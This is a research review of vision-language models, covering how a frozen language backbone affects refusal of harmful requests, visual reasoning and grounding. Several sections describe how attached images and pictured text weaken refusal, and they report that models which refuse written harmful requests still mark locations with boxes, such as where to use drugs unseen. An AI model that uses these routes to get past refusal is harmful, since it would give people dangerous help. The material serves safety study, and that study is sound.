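Yang and colleagues measured the modality gap in several models by comparing the average and spread of the image vectors with those of the text vectors at each layer, adding up the differences and taking the logarithm. Models with a larger gap after full training tended to give unsafe answers more often, with a correlation of 0.71. The correlation was 0.78 for the gap after the first stage of training.

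These correlations are weak evidence because they come from so few models. With five models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The paper mentions five models but names only four, and its appendix lists gap scores for a slightly different set of five. In the appendix, LLaVA's LoRA and fully fine-tuned versions have the same first-stage gap, so the five models listed there have only three different values. Size may also be a confounding factor, because the larger LLaVA has a smaller gap but is also built on a chat model that refuses more reliably.

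The researchers therefore also tried to reduce the gap directly. They added a penalty to first-stage training, when only the projector learns:

L = L_caption + λ · (1/mn) · Σₐ Σ_b ‖vₐ − t_b‖²

L_caption is the usual error in predicting the caption. The m vectors vₐ are the visual tokens, the n vectors t_b are the embeddings of the caption's words, and λ controls the strength of the penalty. Because the penalty averages the squared distances between visual tokens and word embeddings, it pulls each visual token toward the average word embedding of its caption. For example, if a caption's two word embeddings were the single numbers 1 and 3, a visual token at 10 would have a penalty of (81 + 49)/2 = 65, while one at 2, their average, would have the minimum penalty of 1.

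| Model and test | Unsafe answers, ordinary projector training | Unsafe answers, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4, harmful requests with web photographs | 55.7% | 38.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B with LoRA, harmful requests with web photographs | 68.3% | 52.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B with LoRA, MM-SafetyBench with generated pictures | 31.4% | 29.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B with LoRA, MM-SafetyBench with pictures of words | 30.4% | 25.9% |
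| LLaVA-1.5-7B with LoRA, FigStep | 59.0% | 58.8% |

This is better evidence than the correlations because the researchers changed the projector's training and measured the effect. If MiniGPT-4's backbone stayed frozen, as in the original recipe, projector training alone can change refusal when an image is attached by 17 percentage points. The paper reports a larger improvement for MiniGPT-4, from an average of 54.4% to 30.1%, but that average includes pictures optimized to defeat refusal, so the web photographs are a better guide to ordinary use.

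The penalty could also have made the model safer by removing information from the visual tokens. This probably wasn't the main reason LLaVA became safer, since most of its visual scores changed little. The paper reports that its average over ten tests fell from 49.6 to 48.5, although the individual scores listed average 47.1 and 46.5. The paper doesn't give these scores for MiniGPT-4.

The penalty helped mainly when a request's harmful content was written in the text. It made almost no difference on FigStep, where the harmful content is in the picture. Even with web photographs, LLaVA's rate was still twice Vicuna's text-only rate of 26.1%. The gap seems to explain only part of the lost refusal.

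### Newer models and openly harmful requests

An attached image has much less effect on many recent models. Li and colleagues gave their ten models 472 openly harmful written requests, alone and with several kinds of image. The table shows how often some of the models refused.

| Model | No image | Blank image | Harmless photograph | Harmful image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 85.2% | 90.9% | 76.9% |
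| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 95.6% | 99.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8% | 97.0% | 99.2% | 96.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 91.2% | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 98.2% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 71.8% | 77.3% | 67.8% |

Eight of the ten models refused at least as often with a harmless photograph attached as with text alone. A harmful image lowered the refusal rate by more than 10 points in two models, Qwen2.5-VL and GLM-4.1V. In about half the cases where a harmful image led Qwen2.5-VL to answer a request it otherwise refused, the model mentioned the image before complying. The image may have changed how the model interpreted the request.

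These results show that visual tokens don't inevitably disable refusal. But Li and colleagues don't describe any of the ten backbones as frozen, and developers may have included harmful requests with images in the models' safety training. So the results aren't evidence that a frozen backbone would do as well. The researchers also chose requests that models usually refuse as text, and results might differ for less obviously harmful requests.

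Other comparisons differ on the direction of the effect. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) reports that four models accessed through public interfaces gave less harmful answers to requests with images than to equivalent text. In *Text2VLM* (2025), LLaVA and VILA models refused less often when part of a request was in an image, especially for medical requests. They already refused few of the text versions of other kinds of request, so their refusal rates on those could not fall much.

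### When the harmful content is in the picture

Moving harmful content into the image weakens refusal even in recent models. In the MM-SafetyBench comparison by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL refused 82.0% of the text versions but only 49.8% of the versions with images. GPT-5.4-mini fell from 83.0% to 57.0%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 69.0% to 46.9%. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL refused openly harmful text just as often with a harmless photograph as without one. For this model, where the harmful content appears seems to matter more than whether an image is present.

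The modality gap alone doesn't explain this well. Li and colleagues also tested a neutral instruction that asked for the steps of an activity shown in the image. InternVL3.5-8B refused 57.8% of the time when the image was a harmful picture and 89.2% when it contained the harmful request as text. For GLM-4.1V, refusal rose from 10.4% to 61.7%. Both kinds of image reach the language model as visual tokens, so a general failure to refuse image inputs should have affected both. Text may trigger refusal more easily because the model reads it as language, but it also states the request more explicitly than a picture does.

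A frozen backbone is probably at a particular disadvantage here. Its refusal training covered words, so it depends on the vision encoder and projector to represent a dangerous scene in a way that triggers refusal. *Steering to Say No* (2026), which describes a method for adjusting refusal in vision-language models, also found that the visual input contributed only weakly to refusal. The method needed a separate training objective to strengthen that contribution.

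Another possible explanation is that the model detects danger too late in its layers. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, converted each layer's internal vector into scores for vocabulary words and measured how strongly those scores favored words such as "sorry" and "cannot". This refusal signal was weaker and peaked in later layers for indirect jailbreak requests than for direct requests. Adding a generated picture delayed it further. The model gave unsafe answers more often when the signal peaked later.

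But a direct harmful request with a matching picture still produced a strong signal throughout the network. This fits the results from Li and colleagues, in which many models still refused direct requests when an image was attached. The delay is also only correlated with the unsafe answers. It might cause them, or both might result from the model failing to recognize an indirect request as harmful.

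### Refusal directions learned from text still work with images

When an image prevents refusal, the model may have lost the ability to refuse such inputs, or the input may fail to activate that ability. To test this, Zhang and colleagues looked for a refusal direction in four models, including Llama 3.2 Vision. They used only text, comparing each model's average internal vector for harmful requests it refused with its average for harmless requests.

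The researchers then gave each model 50 harmless requests with images and moved its internal vectors along this direction. The models began to refuse between 68% and 92% of the requests. For comparison, the researchers also moved the vectors by the same amount in the opposite direction and in an unrelated one.

| Change to the internal vector | LLaVA-1.5, requests refused | LLaVA-NeXT, requests refused | Qwen2.5-VL, requests refused | Llama 3.2 Vision, requests refused |
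|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toward refusal | 78% | 68% | 92% | 82% |
| Away from refusal | 6% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| In an unrelated direction | 4% | 18% | 0% | 0% |

A direction found with text can therefore still cause refusal when an image is present, but ordinary harmful requests with images often don't move the vectors far enough in that direction. In Llama 3.2 Vision, 89.0% of harmful text requests passed the estimated threshold for refusal, compared with 51.9% of the versions with images. The model's actual refusal rate was also lower with images, at 49.3% compared with 76.2% for text alone.

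Zhang and colleagues' results support a shared refusal direction for text and images, but not an identical refusal boundary, although they sometimes describe the boundary as unchanged. Their method estimates a separate threshold for each because the amount of movement needed to cause a refusal differs. These estimates are rough, since each threshold is the median for 20 harmless inputs.

Li and colleagues ran neuron experiments that support the same conclusion. They disabled the neurons they had found using harmful text, then gave the models the neutral instruction with a harmful picture. Refusal fell by about 20 percentage points on average. A similar search using harmful pictures found no more than nine neurons in any model, and disabling those had no consistent effect.

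Li and colleagues conclude that models represent harm in text compactly and harm in images diffusely, but their analysis of whole directions supports this less clearly. In Qwen2.5-VL, removing 50 directions associated with harmful pictures lowered refusal by 53 points, but removing 50 random directions also lowered it by 25. After subtracting the effect of random removal, removing 50 directions instead of 5 increased the drop only from 22 to 28 points. For text, removing five directions lowered refusal by 5 points, so those directions can't account for most text-only refusal.

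Because the direction is shared, a builder may be able to recover some refusal of requests with images while keeping the backbone frozen. The projector would have to produce visual tokens that move harmful requests past the refusal threshold and leave harmless ones below it.

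## How much visual reasoning is lost when the language model stays frozen?

The loss ranges from almost nothing to most of a model's visual ability, depending on the task, how the image enters the language model, and what the builder trains instead. In models with cross-attention adapters, freezing has reduced performance only a little on questions about ordinary photographs, but more on reading text and diagrams. In models that use visual tokens, early systems with frozen language models did much worse than those with trained ones. By 2026, very large frozen models with small trained projectors could answer many college-level questions about images, though the best-studied one could hardly compare one image with another.

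### The experiments that led builders to unfreeze

In the first careful comparison, freezing the language model gave better results. Alayrac and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Flamingo, which takes in images through cross-attention, with its language model either frozen or trained along with the new layers. They tested both versions on captioning and on questions about images and videos, with four solved examples in each prompt. The frozen version averaged 70.7% of the best published scores, and the trained version averaged 62.7%. On questions that need outside knowledge as well as the picture, accuracy was 42.1% with freezing and 33.7% without. The researchers attributed the drop to catastrophic forgetting in the trained language model.

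*VILA* (2023), an NVIDIA project, found the opposite with visual tokens. Its researchers put a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model through pretraining on webpages with images, then visual instruction tuning. They tried freezing the language model in both stages, in only the first, and in neither.

| Language model | Projector | Score, no examples in the prompt | Score, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
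| Frozen in both stages | Transformer block | 13.4 | 37.5 |
| Frozen in pretraining only | Transformer block | 66.8 | 57.6 |
| Trained in both stages | Transformer block | 66.8 | 68.8 |
| Trained in both stages | single linear layer | 68.7 | 70.9 |

The fully frozen model did very badly, but it may have received more visual information than its first score indicates. Giving it four examples raised its score on one captioning test from 17.4 to 60.2. Examples mainly show a model what kind of answer to give, so part of the problem was probably that it was giving the wrong kind. Llama 2 also seems to have been the base version, without chat training, so freezing it meant that it was never trained to follow instructions, as a frozen chat model would have been.

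In the second row, freezing the language model during pretraining made no difference without examples, but the frozen model got worse when it saw four examples, whereas the trained models improved. The VILA researchers suggest that learning from examples requires image and text vectors to become similar in the deeper layers. They observed more of this similarity in the models whose language weights had trained longer. Similarity can't be the whole explanation, because image and text vectors also grow much more similar with depth in the frozen GLM-5.2, at least when researchers compare their averages.

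*VILA* also weakened the main argument for freezing. Visual training lowered Llama 2's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 46.0% to 40.7%. Adding a million text-only instructions to the second stage of training raised the score to 51.4%, about the same as the 51.2% that Llama 2 reached after training on those text instructions alone.

By early 2024, some researchers no longer tested a fully frozen language model. *Prismatic VLMs* (2024) took the LLaVA-1.5 recipe, which uses visual tokens, and dropped the first stage, the only one in which the language model is frozen. This saved 20 to 25% of the training cost and slightly improved the overall results. Training the vision encoder made the model significantly worse, especially at locating objects. The experiment shows that builders can skip a separate projector stage if they are going to train the language model anyway, but it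 doesn't measure how much visual ability is lost when the language model stays frozen throughout.

### Does it matter how the image enters?

Flamingo and VILA differed in so many ways that their conflicting results are hard to interpret. *What matters when building vision-language models?* (Laurençon, Tronchon and colleagues, 2024) compared both ways of feeding in images with the same amount of training data. The scores are averages over four tests, again with four examples in the prompt.

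| How the image enters | Language model and vision encoder | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 729 visual tokens | frozen | 51.8 |
| 64 visual tokens from a trained resampler | frozen | 60.3 |
| Cross-attention | frozen | 66.7 |
| Cross-attention | LoRA | 67.3 |
| 64 visual tokens from a trained resampler | LoRA | 69.5 |

Unfreezing the language model with LoRA added 9.2 points with visual tokens and only 0.6 with cross-attention. The paper's text gives the first gain as 12.9 points, which doesn't match its table. LoRA also changed the vision encoder, so some of the gain may have come from better image features. The researchers used LoRA because training all the weights with visual tokens was unstable, even at much lower learning rates.

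*Efficient Architectures for High Resolution Vision-Language Models* (2025) also found that cross-attention clearly outperformed a linear projector when the language model was frozen, probably because cross-attention has more parameters to train. According to *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024), cross-attention layers typically add about a quarter as many parameters as the language model already has.

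Models with cross-attention still lost some visual reasoning when the language model stayed frozen. *NVLM* (2024), also from NVIDIA, compared frozen and trained language models of two sizes during visual instruction tuning.

| Test | 72B, frozen | 72B, trained | 34B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (everyday photographs) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 84.5 |
| RealWorldQA (real-world scenes) | 65.3 | 66.1 | 64.8 |
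| MMMU (college-level questions, validation set) | 54.4 | 57.4 | 54.0 |
| MathVista (mathematics with figures) | 60.6 | 64.6 | 59.2 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 76.2 | 80.2 | 78.2 |
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 76.4 | 82.9 | 79.2 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 76.2 | 82.9 | 79.4 |
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 76.2 | 84.2 | 79.6 |

Freezing did not lower scores on everyday photographs, but it lowered them by 3 to 4 points on reasoning and by 4 to 8 points on text, charts and diagrams. Overall, the frozen 72-billion-parameter model was about as good as a trained model half its size, though it was worse at reading.

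But Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 with a cross-attention adapter, which also had a frozen language model, scored 92.2% on DocVQA and 83.2% on ChartQA, both higher than NVLM's trained cross-attention model. These scores show that a frozen language model can read documents well. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing, because Meta used different data and trained its image encoder.

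The NVLM researchers still preferred to train the language model, because they could protect its text abilities by mixing high-quality text into the visual training. After that training, the 72-billion-parameter cross-attention model's average on four text tests rose from 79.8 to 82.3. The tests covered knowledge, mathematics and programming but did not measure refusal.

### What a model can answer without the image

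Early frozen systems also had a poor reputation because of their scores on MMMU. BLIP-2 scored 34.0% and MiniGPT-4 scored 27.6%, while random guessing would score 23.9%. *MMMU* (2023), which introduced the test, also tested the two systems' language models on the text of the questions alone. FlanT5, the language model in BLIP-2, scored 31.2%, and Vicuna-13B, the one in MiniGPT-4, scored 31.0%.

These text-only scores serve as blind controls because freezing left both language models unchanged. BLIP-2 scored 2.8 points higher with images than its language model did without them, while MiniGPT-4 scored 3.4 points lower. The evaluators replaced any reply that contained no valid choice with a randomly selected choice, so answering in the wrong format would move a system's score toward chance.

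Training the language model did not help much on MMMU either. LLaVA-1.5, built on a Vicuna model of the same size, scored 33.6%, slightly less than BLIP-2 and only 2.6 points above the text-only Vicuna. The low scores of 2023 are therefore weak evidence against freezing in particular.

Blind controls, which test a system without the image, matter even more with a strong language model, because a frozen system built on one could beat a smaller trained system while using the image less. The difference between a system's scores with and without the image is a better measure of what its visual parts contribute than the score with the image alone.

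### A projector on a 743-billion-parameter model

Lee and colleagues at Base Labs ran such controls for their projector on the frozen GLM-5.2 and for a similar one on Nemotron-3-Ultra, a frozen model with 550 billion parameters. They took the vision encoder from Kimi K2.6, which can already process images, and adapted that model's projector as a starting point, so the visual parts benefited from earlier training with another language model.

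| Test | Random guessing | GLM-5.2 without image | GLM-5.2 with image | Nemotron without image | Nemotron with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 26.4% | 63.6% | 71.4% | 60.9% | 67.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 12.2% | 42.3% | 56.8% | 39.7% | 56.9% |
| BLINK, one image | 41.9% | 41.7% | 50.9% | 41.2% | 56.6% |
| BLINK, several images | 37.1% | 37.8% | 39.6% | 38.1% | 46.9% |

GLM-5.2's 71.4% on MMMU is more than twice BLIP-2's score, but most of that comes from the language model, which gets 63.6% without the images. On MMMU-Pro, images raised its accuracy by 14.5 points, equivalent to about a quarter of the questions it had missed without them. Images raised the later GLM-5.3's accuracy by 21 points, from 41.9% to 62.9%. Heavy noise over the images reduced GLM-5.3's accuracy to 41.3% on most of the same questions, about its score with no images.

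Larger language models also made better use of the same visual input, up to 14 billion parameters. For the four frozen Qwen3 models, with the same encoder and training data, MMMU-Pro accuracy after the full training was 31.9% with 4 billion parameters, 41.3% with 8 billion, 45.3% with 14 billion and 43.4% with 32 billion. Scores without the image stayed flat, so the improvement did not come from better guessing. These accuracies include the gain from reinforcement learning, which restored the smaller models' suppressed reasoning and added over 5 points for each of the two smallest models but nothing for the largest.

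Model size helped less with perception. On BLINK's single-image tasks, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 52.6%, slightly above GLM-5.2's 50.9%. Images raised GLM-5.2's accuracy by 24.4 points on spatial relations and 20.2 on relative depth, but by only 4.1 on object localization, where the model chooses which of two boxes fits an object better. Images lowered its accuracy by 14.1 points on relative reflectance, where it chooses which of two marked points has the darker surface. Lee and colleagues suggest that reasoning about the picture led the model to abandon a better guess.

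The clearest failure was on questions with several images, where GLM-5.2 gained only 1.8 points. The scoring program could not find an answer in 44.5% of its responses, compared with 1.7% without images, and replaced those responses with random choices. If the responses without a recognizable answer were spread evenly over the questions, the remaining responses were right about 42% of the time, so formatting problems explain only a small part of the poor result.

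Lee and colleagues attribute the failure to their training data, which always showed one image at a time, and conclude that the ability to compare images does not emerge from such data at any size. That conclusion looks too strong, because Nemotron gained 8.8 points on the same tasks even though 30% of its responses had no recognizable answer.

### How do jointly trained models compare?

The Base Labs study didn't include a version with an unfrozen language model, so the comparison has to come from other systems. The most similar to its Qwen3 systems are the Qwen3-VL models, which Alibaba built on the same language models. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes training only the projector at first, on about 67 billion tokens, and then every weight, on more than 2 trillion tokens.

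*Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning* (2025) tested the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and two similar models on visual tasks, most of them from BLINK, then trained each model on 1,000 examples per task. It trained the language model with LoRA and froze the projector. Lee and colleagues later used the same training recipe on GLM-5.2, but trained the projector and froze the language model. The table shows accuracy before and after training on the six tasks that both studies tested with the standard BLINK questions.

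| BLINK task | GLM-5.2, projector trained | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, LoRA | Qwen3-VL-4B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object localization | 47.5% → 63.1% | 56.6% → 75.4% | 59.0% → 79.5% |
| Visual similarity | 57.8% → 84.4% | 50.4% → 89.6% | 82.2% → 91.1% |
| Art style | 53.8% → 76.9% | 55.6% → 83.8% | 77.8% → 78.6% |
| Semantic correspondence | 23.7% → 40.3% | 32.4% → 41.0% | 39.6% → 61.2% |
| Relative reflectance | 27.6% → 35.8% | 45.5% → 44.8% | 47.8% → 56.7% |
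| Jigsaw | 50.7% → 56.7% | 49.3% → 53.3% | 84.7% → 83.3% |
| Average of the six | 43.5% → 59.5% | 48.3% → 64.7% | 65.2% → 75.1% |

Before the extra training, the small Qwen3-VL scored almost 22 points higher than a frozen system with far more parameters. The exact difference is uncertain because the studies scored answers differently. Lee and colleagues compared the model's probabilities for the answer options and combined each question's images into one picture.

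The models' improvements are easier to compare than their scores. Training only the projector raised GLM-5.2's average score by 16.0 points, almost the same gain as Qwen2.5-VL got from LoRA. GLM-5.2's low starting scores were therefore not due to a fixed limit on what a projector can add to a frozen model.

The largest improvement was in visual correspondence, where the model has to find the point in a second photograph that matches a marked point in the first. GLM-5.2 rose from 26.2% to 56.4% on BLINK and from 19.2% to 64.0% on a separate test set, but Qwen2.5-VL rose from 29.9% to 88.0% with LoRA on a similar separate set. GLM-5.2's two photographs were pasted together, so its vision encoder processed both at once and could have done some of the matching. The result therefore does not show that a frozen language model can learn to compare images supplied separately.

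The results on college-level questions allow only a rough comparison. Iskandar and colleagues measured the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, which its developers trained on images as well as text, at 42.7% on MMMU-Pro and 54.2% on MMMU. The frozen 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 with a projector, with reasoning turned off, scored 33.2% on MMMU-Pro and 55.3% on MMMU. The jointly trained model did much better on MMMU-Pro, which depends more on the image, and about the same on MMMU. However, Qwen3.5 is also a newer language model, and the two studies again scored answers differently.

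### Equal training time on 3D objects

Iskandar and colleagues used 3D scans to run the controlled experiment that is missing for large frozen image models. Each scan is a cloud of 8,192 colored points, which a frozen encoder turns into 513 feature vectors. They trained a three-layer projector with 8 to 11 million parameters, either alone or together with a LoRA update of 32 to 43 million parameters. Every version got 16 hours on one GPU and the same examples in the same order.

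The table shows how often each system named the object correctly, averaged over two ways of asking.

| Language model | Training | ModelNet40 | Objaverse | OmniObject3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | projector only | 62.8% | 64.0% | 44.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | projector and LoRA | 53.5% | 63.2% | 39.8% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | projector only | 59.6% | 60.9% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | projector and LoRA | 58.9% | 69.9% | 47.7% |
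| Qwen3.5 9B | projector only | 61.0% | 70.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | projector and LoRA | 55.7% | 70.7% | 48.1% |

Training only the projector did better in six of the nine comparisons, though by less than a point in three of them. On a captioning test, the two methods nearly tied. Part of the frozen systems' advantage came from speed, because they processed about twice as many examples in the same time. After equal numbers of examples, they were still ahead on ModelNet40 but behind on Objaverse.

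According to the paper, there is generally no evidence that joint training does better at any point. The smaller Qwen3.5 is a clear exception, with joint training ahead on Objaverse at all five checkpoints, by as much as 10 points. But freezing may not be the cause of this difference. In another run, the researchers kept the same language model frozen and trained the projector on short captions first and complex questions afterwards, rather than mixing the two. Objaverse accuracy rose from 60.9% to 75.2%, while ModelNet40 accuracy fell from 59.6% to 53.9%. The order of the data mattered about as much as whether the language model was frozen.

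Only joint training changed the language models themselves. Llama's answers collapsed on programming as well as on instruction following and mathematics, and its programming score fell from 64.0% to zero. The smaller Qwen3.5 dropped from 80.4% to 38.8% on instruction following and from 90.9% to 82.0% on school mathematics, but its general knowledge scores hardly changed. Llama's LoRA learning rate was ten times that of the Qwen models, which may be why its scores fell so much more. NVLM's text scores rose after visual training, so these losses aren't inevitable when builders include good text data.

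The jointly trained Qwen models also lost some of their visual skills. On a test of locating an object in a photograph, the smaller model fell from 20.9% to 1.8%, often because it described the object instead of giving coordinates. Its MMMU-Pro score rose from 32.6% to 37.2%, but Iskandar and colleagues consider this gain misleading. They scored that test by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, so a model could score well even if it had stopped producing usable answers.

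These results are encouraging for recognizing and describing things in images, which is what the 3D tests measure. Each scan shows a single object, and a correct answer usually needs only its general type. The encoder had also learned from images and captions, so its features were already related to language. The tests don't require a model to read a document, follow a chart or compare two scenes. NVLM's results suggest that freezing hurts performance more on those tasks and much less on questions about everyday photographs. The Qwen results are also less relevant to text-only chat models, because Qwen3.5 had already learned to process images. Llama had not, and its frozen version did better on all three classification tests.

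### Why does a gap remain?

Small projectors are the usual explanation for the poor results of frozen models. *NVLM* gives this explanation for frozen models with visual tokens and cites *VILA* as evidence. But *VILA* gave its frozen model a larger projector to rule out that problem, and the model still failed. Laurençon and colleagues provide better support, since a trained resampler added 8.5 points while the language model stayed frozen.

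Later results suggest that projector size isn't the main limit for large models. The same 50-million-parameter design worked much better with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 than with a 4-billion-parameter one. When Lee and colleagues trained GLM-5.2's projector for a single task, its average score on the other 13 BLINK tasks changed by between −0.2 and +7.4 points. If the projector had already been at capacity, learning the new task should have lowered its scores on the others. But they trained a separate projector for each task, so the experiment doesn't show whether one projector could learn them all.

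Differences in training data could explain much of the gap. The main GLM-5.2 projector was trained on 131,072 conversations of up to 5,120 tokens each, or at most 0.67 billion tokens in total. Qwen3-VL used about 100 times as many tokens to train its projector alone, and its later data included large collections on counting, spatial relations and locating objects. Just 1,000 suitable examples substantially improved GLM-5.2 on several of these skills. Data also mattered more than freezing in Flamingo, where removing webpages that mix images and text lowered the overall score by 17 points, about twice the effect of unfreezing the language model.

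More data may not be enough if a task requires the language model to relate visual tokens to one another in a new way. The projector can change the vectors that enter a frozen model's attention matrices but not the matrices themselves. This might make it hard to match small details across pictures, even when the visual tokens contain those details.

*Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning* reports a small experiment that improved Qwen3-VL-4B either with LoRA or with prompt tuning, which leaves the language model frozen. Prompt tuning learns input vectors that are the same for every image, so they can't supply missing visual detail. They can only change how the model uses what it already receives.

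| Task | Before | Prompt tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object localization | 59.0% | 71.3% | 79.5% |
| Semantic correspondence | 39.6% | 49.6% | 61.2% |
| Functional correspondence | 31.5% | 36.3% | 58.9% |

Prompt tuning achieved 60% of LoRA's improvement on object localization but only 17% on functional correspondence, the task of matching parts of different objects that serve the same purpose. Some visual skills therefore seem to need changes inside the language model, or at least much more than a fixed prompt. But LoRA does not always help. It lowered Qwen2.5-VL's score on functional correspondence from 26.7% to 18.5%.

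It is less clear that attention is the part that has to change, because LoRA also altered the other layers. A language model normally lets each token use information only from earlier tokens, which makes little sense for the patches of a picture. Lee and colleagues tested whether this restriction matters in the frozen 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 by letting all the visual tokens exchange information in both directions. They also tried moving the visual tokens to the start of the input. MMMU-Pro accuracy stayed between 32.5% and 33.6% in all four combinations of these settings. The restriction is therefore probably not the problem, but the experiment left the attention matrices frozen, so it can't show whether training them would help.

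Cross-attention adapters don't settle the question either, because their advantage in frozen models could come from the new attention matrices or from the many additional trainable parameters.

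## What happens to grounding and instruction following?

Grounding means tying words to places in an image. A system can mark a place with a point, a bounding box (a rectangle around the object) or a mask, which labels every pixel as object or background. Robots and programs that operate a screen need this kind of output because they have to act at specific positions.

### Why coordinates are hard for a frozen chat model

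*F-LMM* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ways to add grounding, both of which train the language model. In the first, the model writes coordinates as text. A box might appear as [0.25, 0.40, 0.60, 0.90], which gives the positions of its edges as fractions of the image's width and height.

A frozen chat model can write those digits, but its text training didn't teach it which positions in an image they refer to. LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens form a 24-by-24 grid, but the language model receives them as one list. An object centered on token 300 is in the 13th row and 12th column, so it lies about 48% of the way across the image and 52% down. Ordinary text doesn't require this conversion. A projector can add position information to the visual tokens, but the frozen layers still have to turn it into digits, and learned inputs mostly bring out skills a model already has. Even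 when the frozen GLM-5.2 just had to choose between two given boxes, the image helped only slightly.

Freezing the language model makes grounding harder but not impossible. *IAA* (2024) reports results on standard grounding tests for a frozen language model with trained adaptors inside it, so new layers can provide some of the ability that the original ones lack.

The second common method adds a new token to the vocabulary that means "segment this object". When the language model produces the token, a separate segmentation network turns the token's internal vector into a mask. The language model again needs training, because it has to learn when to produce the token.

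### Reading masks from attention maps

Wu and colleagues' F-LMM avoids both methods by reading attention weights that the model already computes. When a vision-language model processes a word, its attention layers calculate how much that word draws on each visual token. These weights form rough maps when arranged in the image's rows and columns, and for a word such as "balloon", some of the maps show the balloon's shape and location.

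A 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, which gives 1,024 maps per word. F-LMM processes them in four steps:

1. If a phrase has several words, it averages their maps.
2. It divides each map by its sum. If a word gives 1% of its attention to one patch of the image, 3% to another and none to the rest, the map then contains 0.25 and 0.75.
3. It enlarges the maps to 64 × 64 and feeds the whole stack to a small image network with 8 million parameters, which scores each position. Positions with a score above zero form the mask.
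4. A second network sharpens the mask. Wu and colleagues adapted it from SAM, a segmentation model trained on a billion masks, and it also receives SAM's own features of the image.

A single linear layer identifies which words in an answer name objects that need a mask. Training the added parts on about 190,000 examples took about 20 hours on eight GPUs. The vision-language model's weights didn't change, so its answers stayed the same.

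The table compares F-LMM with systems whose developers trained the language model for grounding. In the RefCOCO tests, a model must produce a mask of the object that a phrase describes. The score is the area shared by the predicted and correct masks, divided by the total area they cover together. If each mask has 100 pixels and they share 80, the score is 80/120, or 67%. In the narrative test, the model must produce a mask for each object mentioned in a longer description. The last three columns show results for ordinary question answering.

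| System | RefCOCO | RefCOCOg | Narrative grounding | MMBench | VQAv2 | LLaVA-in-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-7B | 74.9 | 67.9 | – | 0.4 | 0.0 | 47.5 |
| PixelLM-7B | 73.0 | 69.3 | 43.1 | 17.4 | 0.0 | 46.4 |
| GLaMM-7B | 78.6 | 74.8 | 55.8 | 36.8 | 24.4 | 32.0 |
| GroundHog-7B | 78.5 | 74.1 | 66.8 | – | – | – |
| F-LMM on LLaVA-1.5-7B | 75.2 | 67.1 | 64.8 | 64.3 | 76.6 | 69.0 |
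| F-LMM on DeepSeekVL-7B | 76.1 | 70.1 | 65.7 | 73.2 | 78.6 | 77.8 |

On short phrases, the best trained systems were 2 to 8 points ahead of these two versions of F-LMM. On longer descriptions, F-LMM beat two of the three trained systems and came within about 2 points of the third. It also scored 46.2 against LISA's 36.8 on a task that requires working out which object a question is about, although it had not been trained for that task. Its lead over LISA came entirely from long questions.

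The trained systems had lost less ability than the zeros in the table suggest. LISA also scored 0.0 on POPE, where guessing would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right, so it had evidently stopped giving answers in the required form. Wu and colleagues observed that such systems often treated a question as a request to segment something and replied with the segmentation token. On LLaVA-in-the-Wild, which accepts free-form answers, LISA still scored about two thirds as high as LLaVA-1.5.

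Training a model to ground does not always ruin its ability to converse. Wu and colleagues attribute the damage to training data that contains little besides simple grounding requests. Newer general-purpose models such as Qwen3-VL write coordinates as text and can still hold a conversation. F-LMM's advantage is that it provides grounding without requiring builders to find the right mixture of data.

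Much of F-LMM's precision comes from SAM. With a small DeepSeekVL model, the attention maps and the first network alone scored 50.8 on narrative grounding, and adding the SAM-based network raised this to 64.9. Other work also finds that the maps are informative but imprecise. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs a Few Attention Heads* describes a method that locates objects with just three attention heads and no training, and *Emergent Visual Grounding in Large Multimodal Models Without Grounding Supervision* (2024) also uses attention maps without grounding data. But *Enhancing Part-Level Point Grounding for Any Open-Source MLLMs* (2026) notes that using the maps directly is less accurate than it could be.

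"Frozen" has a different meaning in this research. F-LMM freezes a finished vision-language model, and LLaVA-1.5's language backbone had already been fully fine-tuned on images. Wu and colleagues did not test a chat model that had kept its original weights throughout. Such a model's attention maps might be just as useful, since the same kind of attention connects its words to the visual tokens. But visual training might be what makes the maps line up with objects.

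### Refusal when the answer is a location

A model that refuses to answer a harmful question in words may still point to the answer. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15,401 pairs of harmful requests. The requests in each pair had the same image and harmful question, but one asked for a written answer and the other for a point or a box. One question, for example, asked which part of a room someone could use to take drugs without the staff noticing. Qwen3-VL-8B refused to answer it in words but drew a box around the area when asked for one.

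The pairs came from three sources. VLSU covers direct harm, BBQ-V asks the model to pick people out by stereotype, and Asimov-2.0 covers physical dangers involving robots. Across five models, the refusal rate was 62.9% for written requests and 19.4% for grounding requests on VLSU, 75.9% and 16.7% on BBQ-V, and 43.8% and 12.7% on Asimov-2.0. Every model refused grounding requests less often than written ones on every test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most cautious, but even it refused only 39.6% of grounding requests on Asimov-2.0, compared with 86.0% of written ones.

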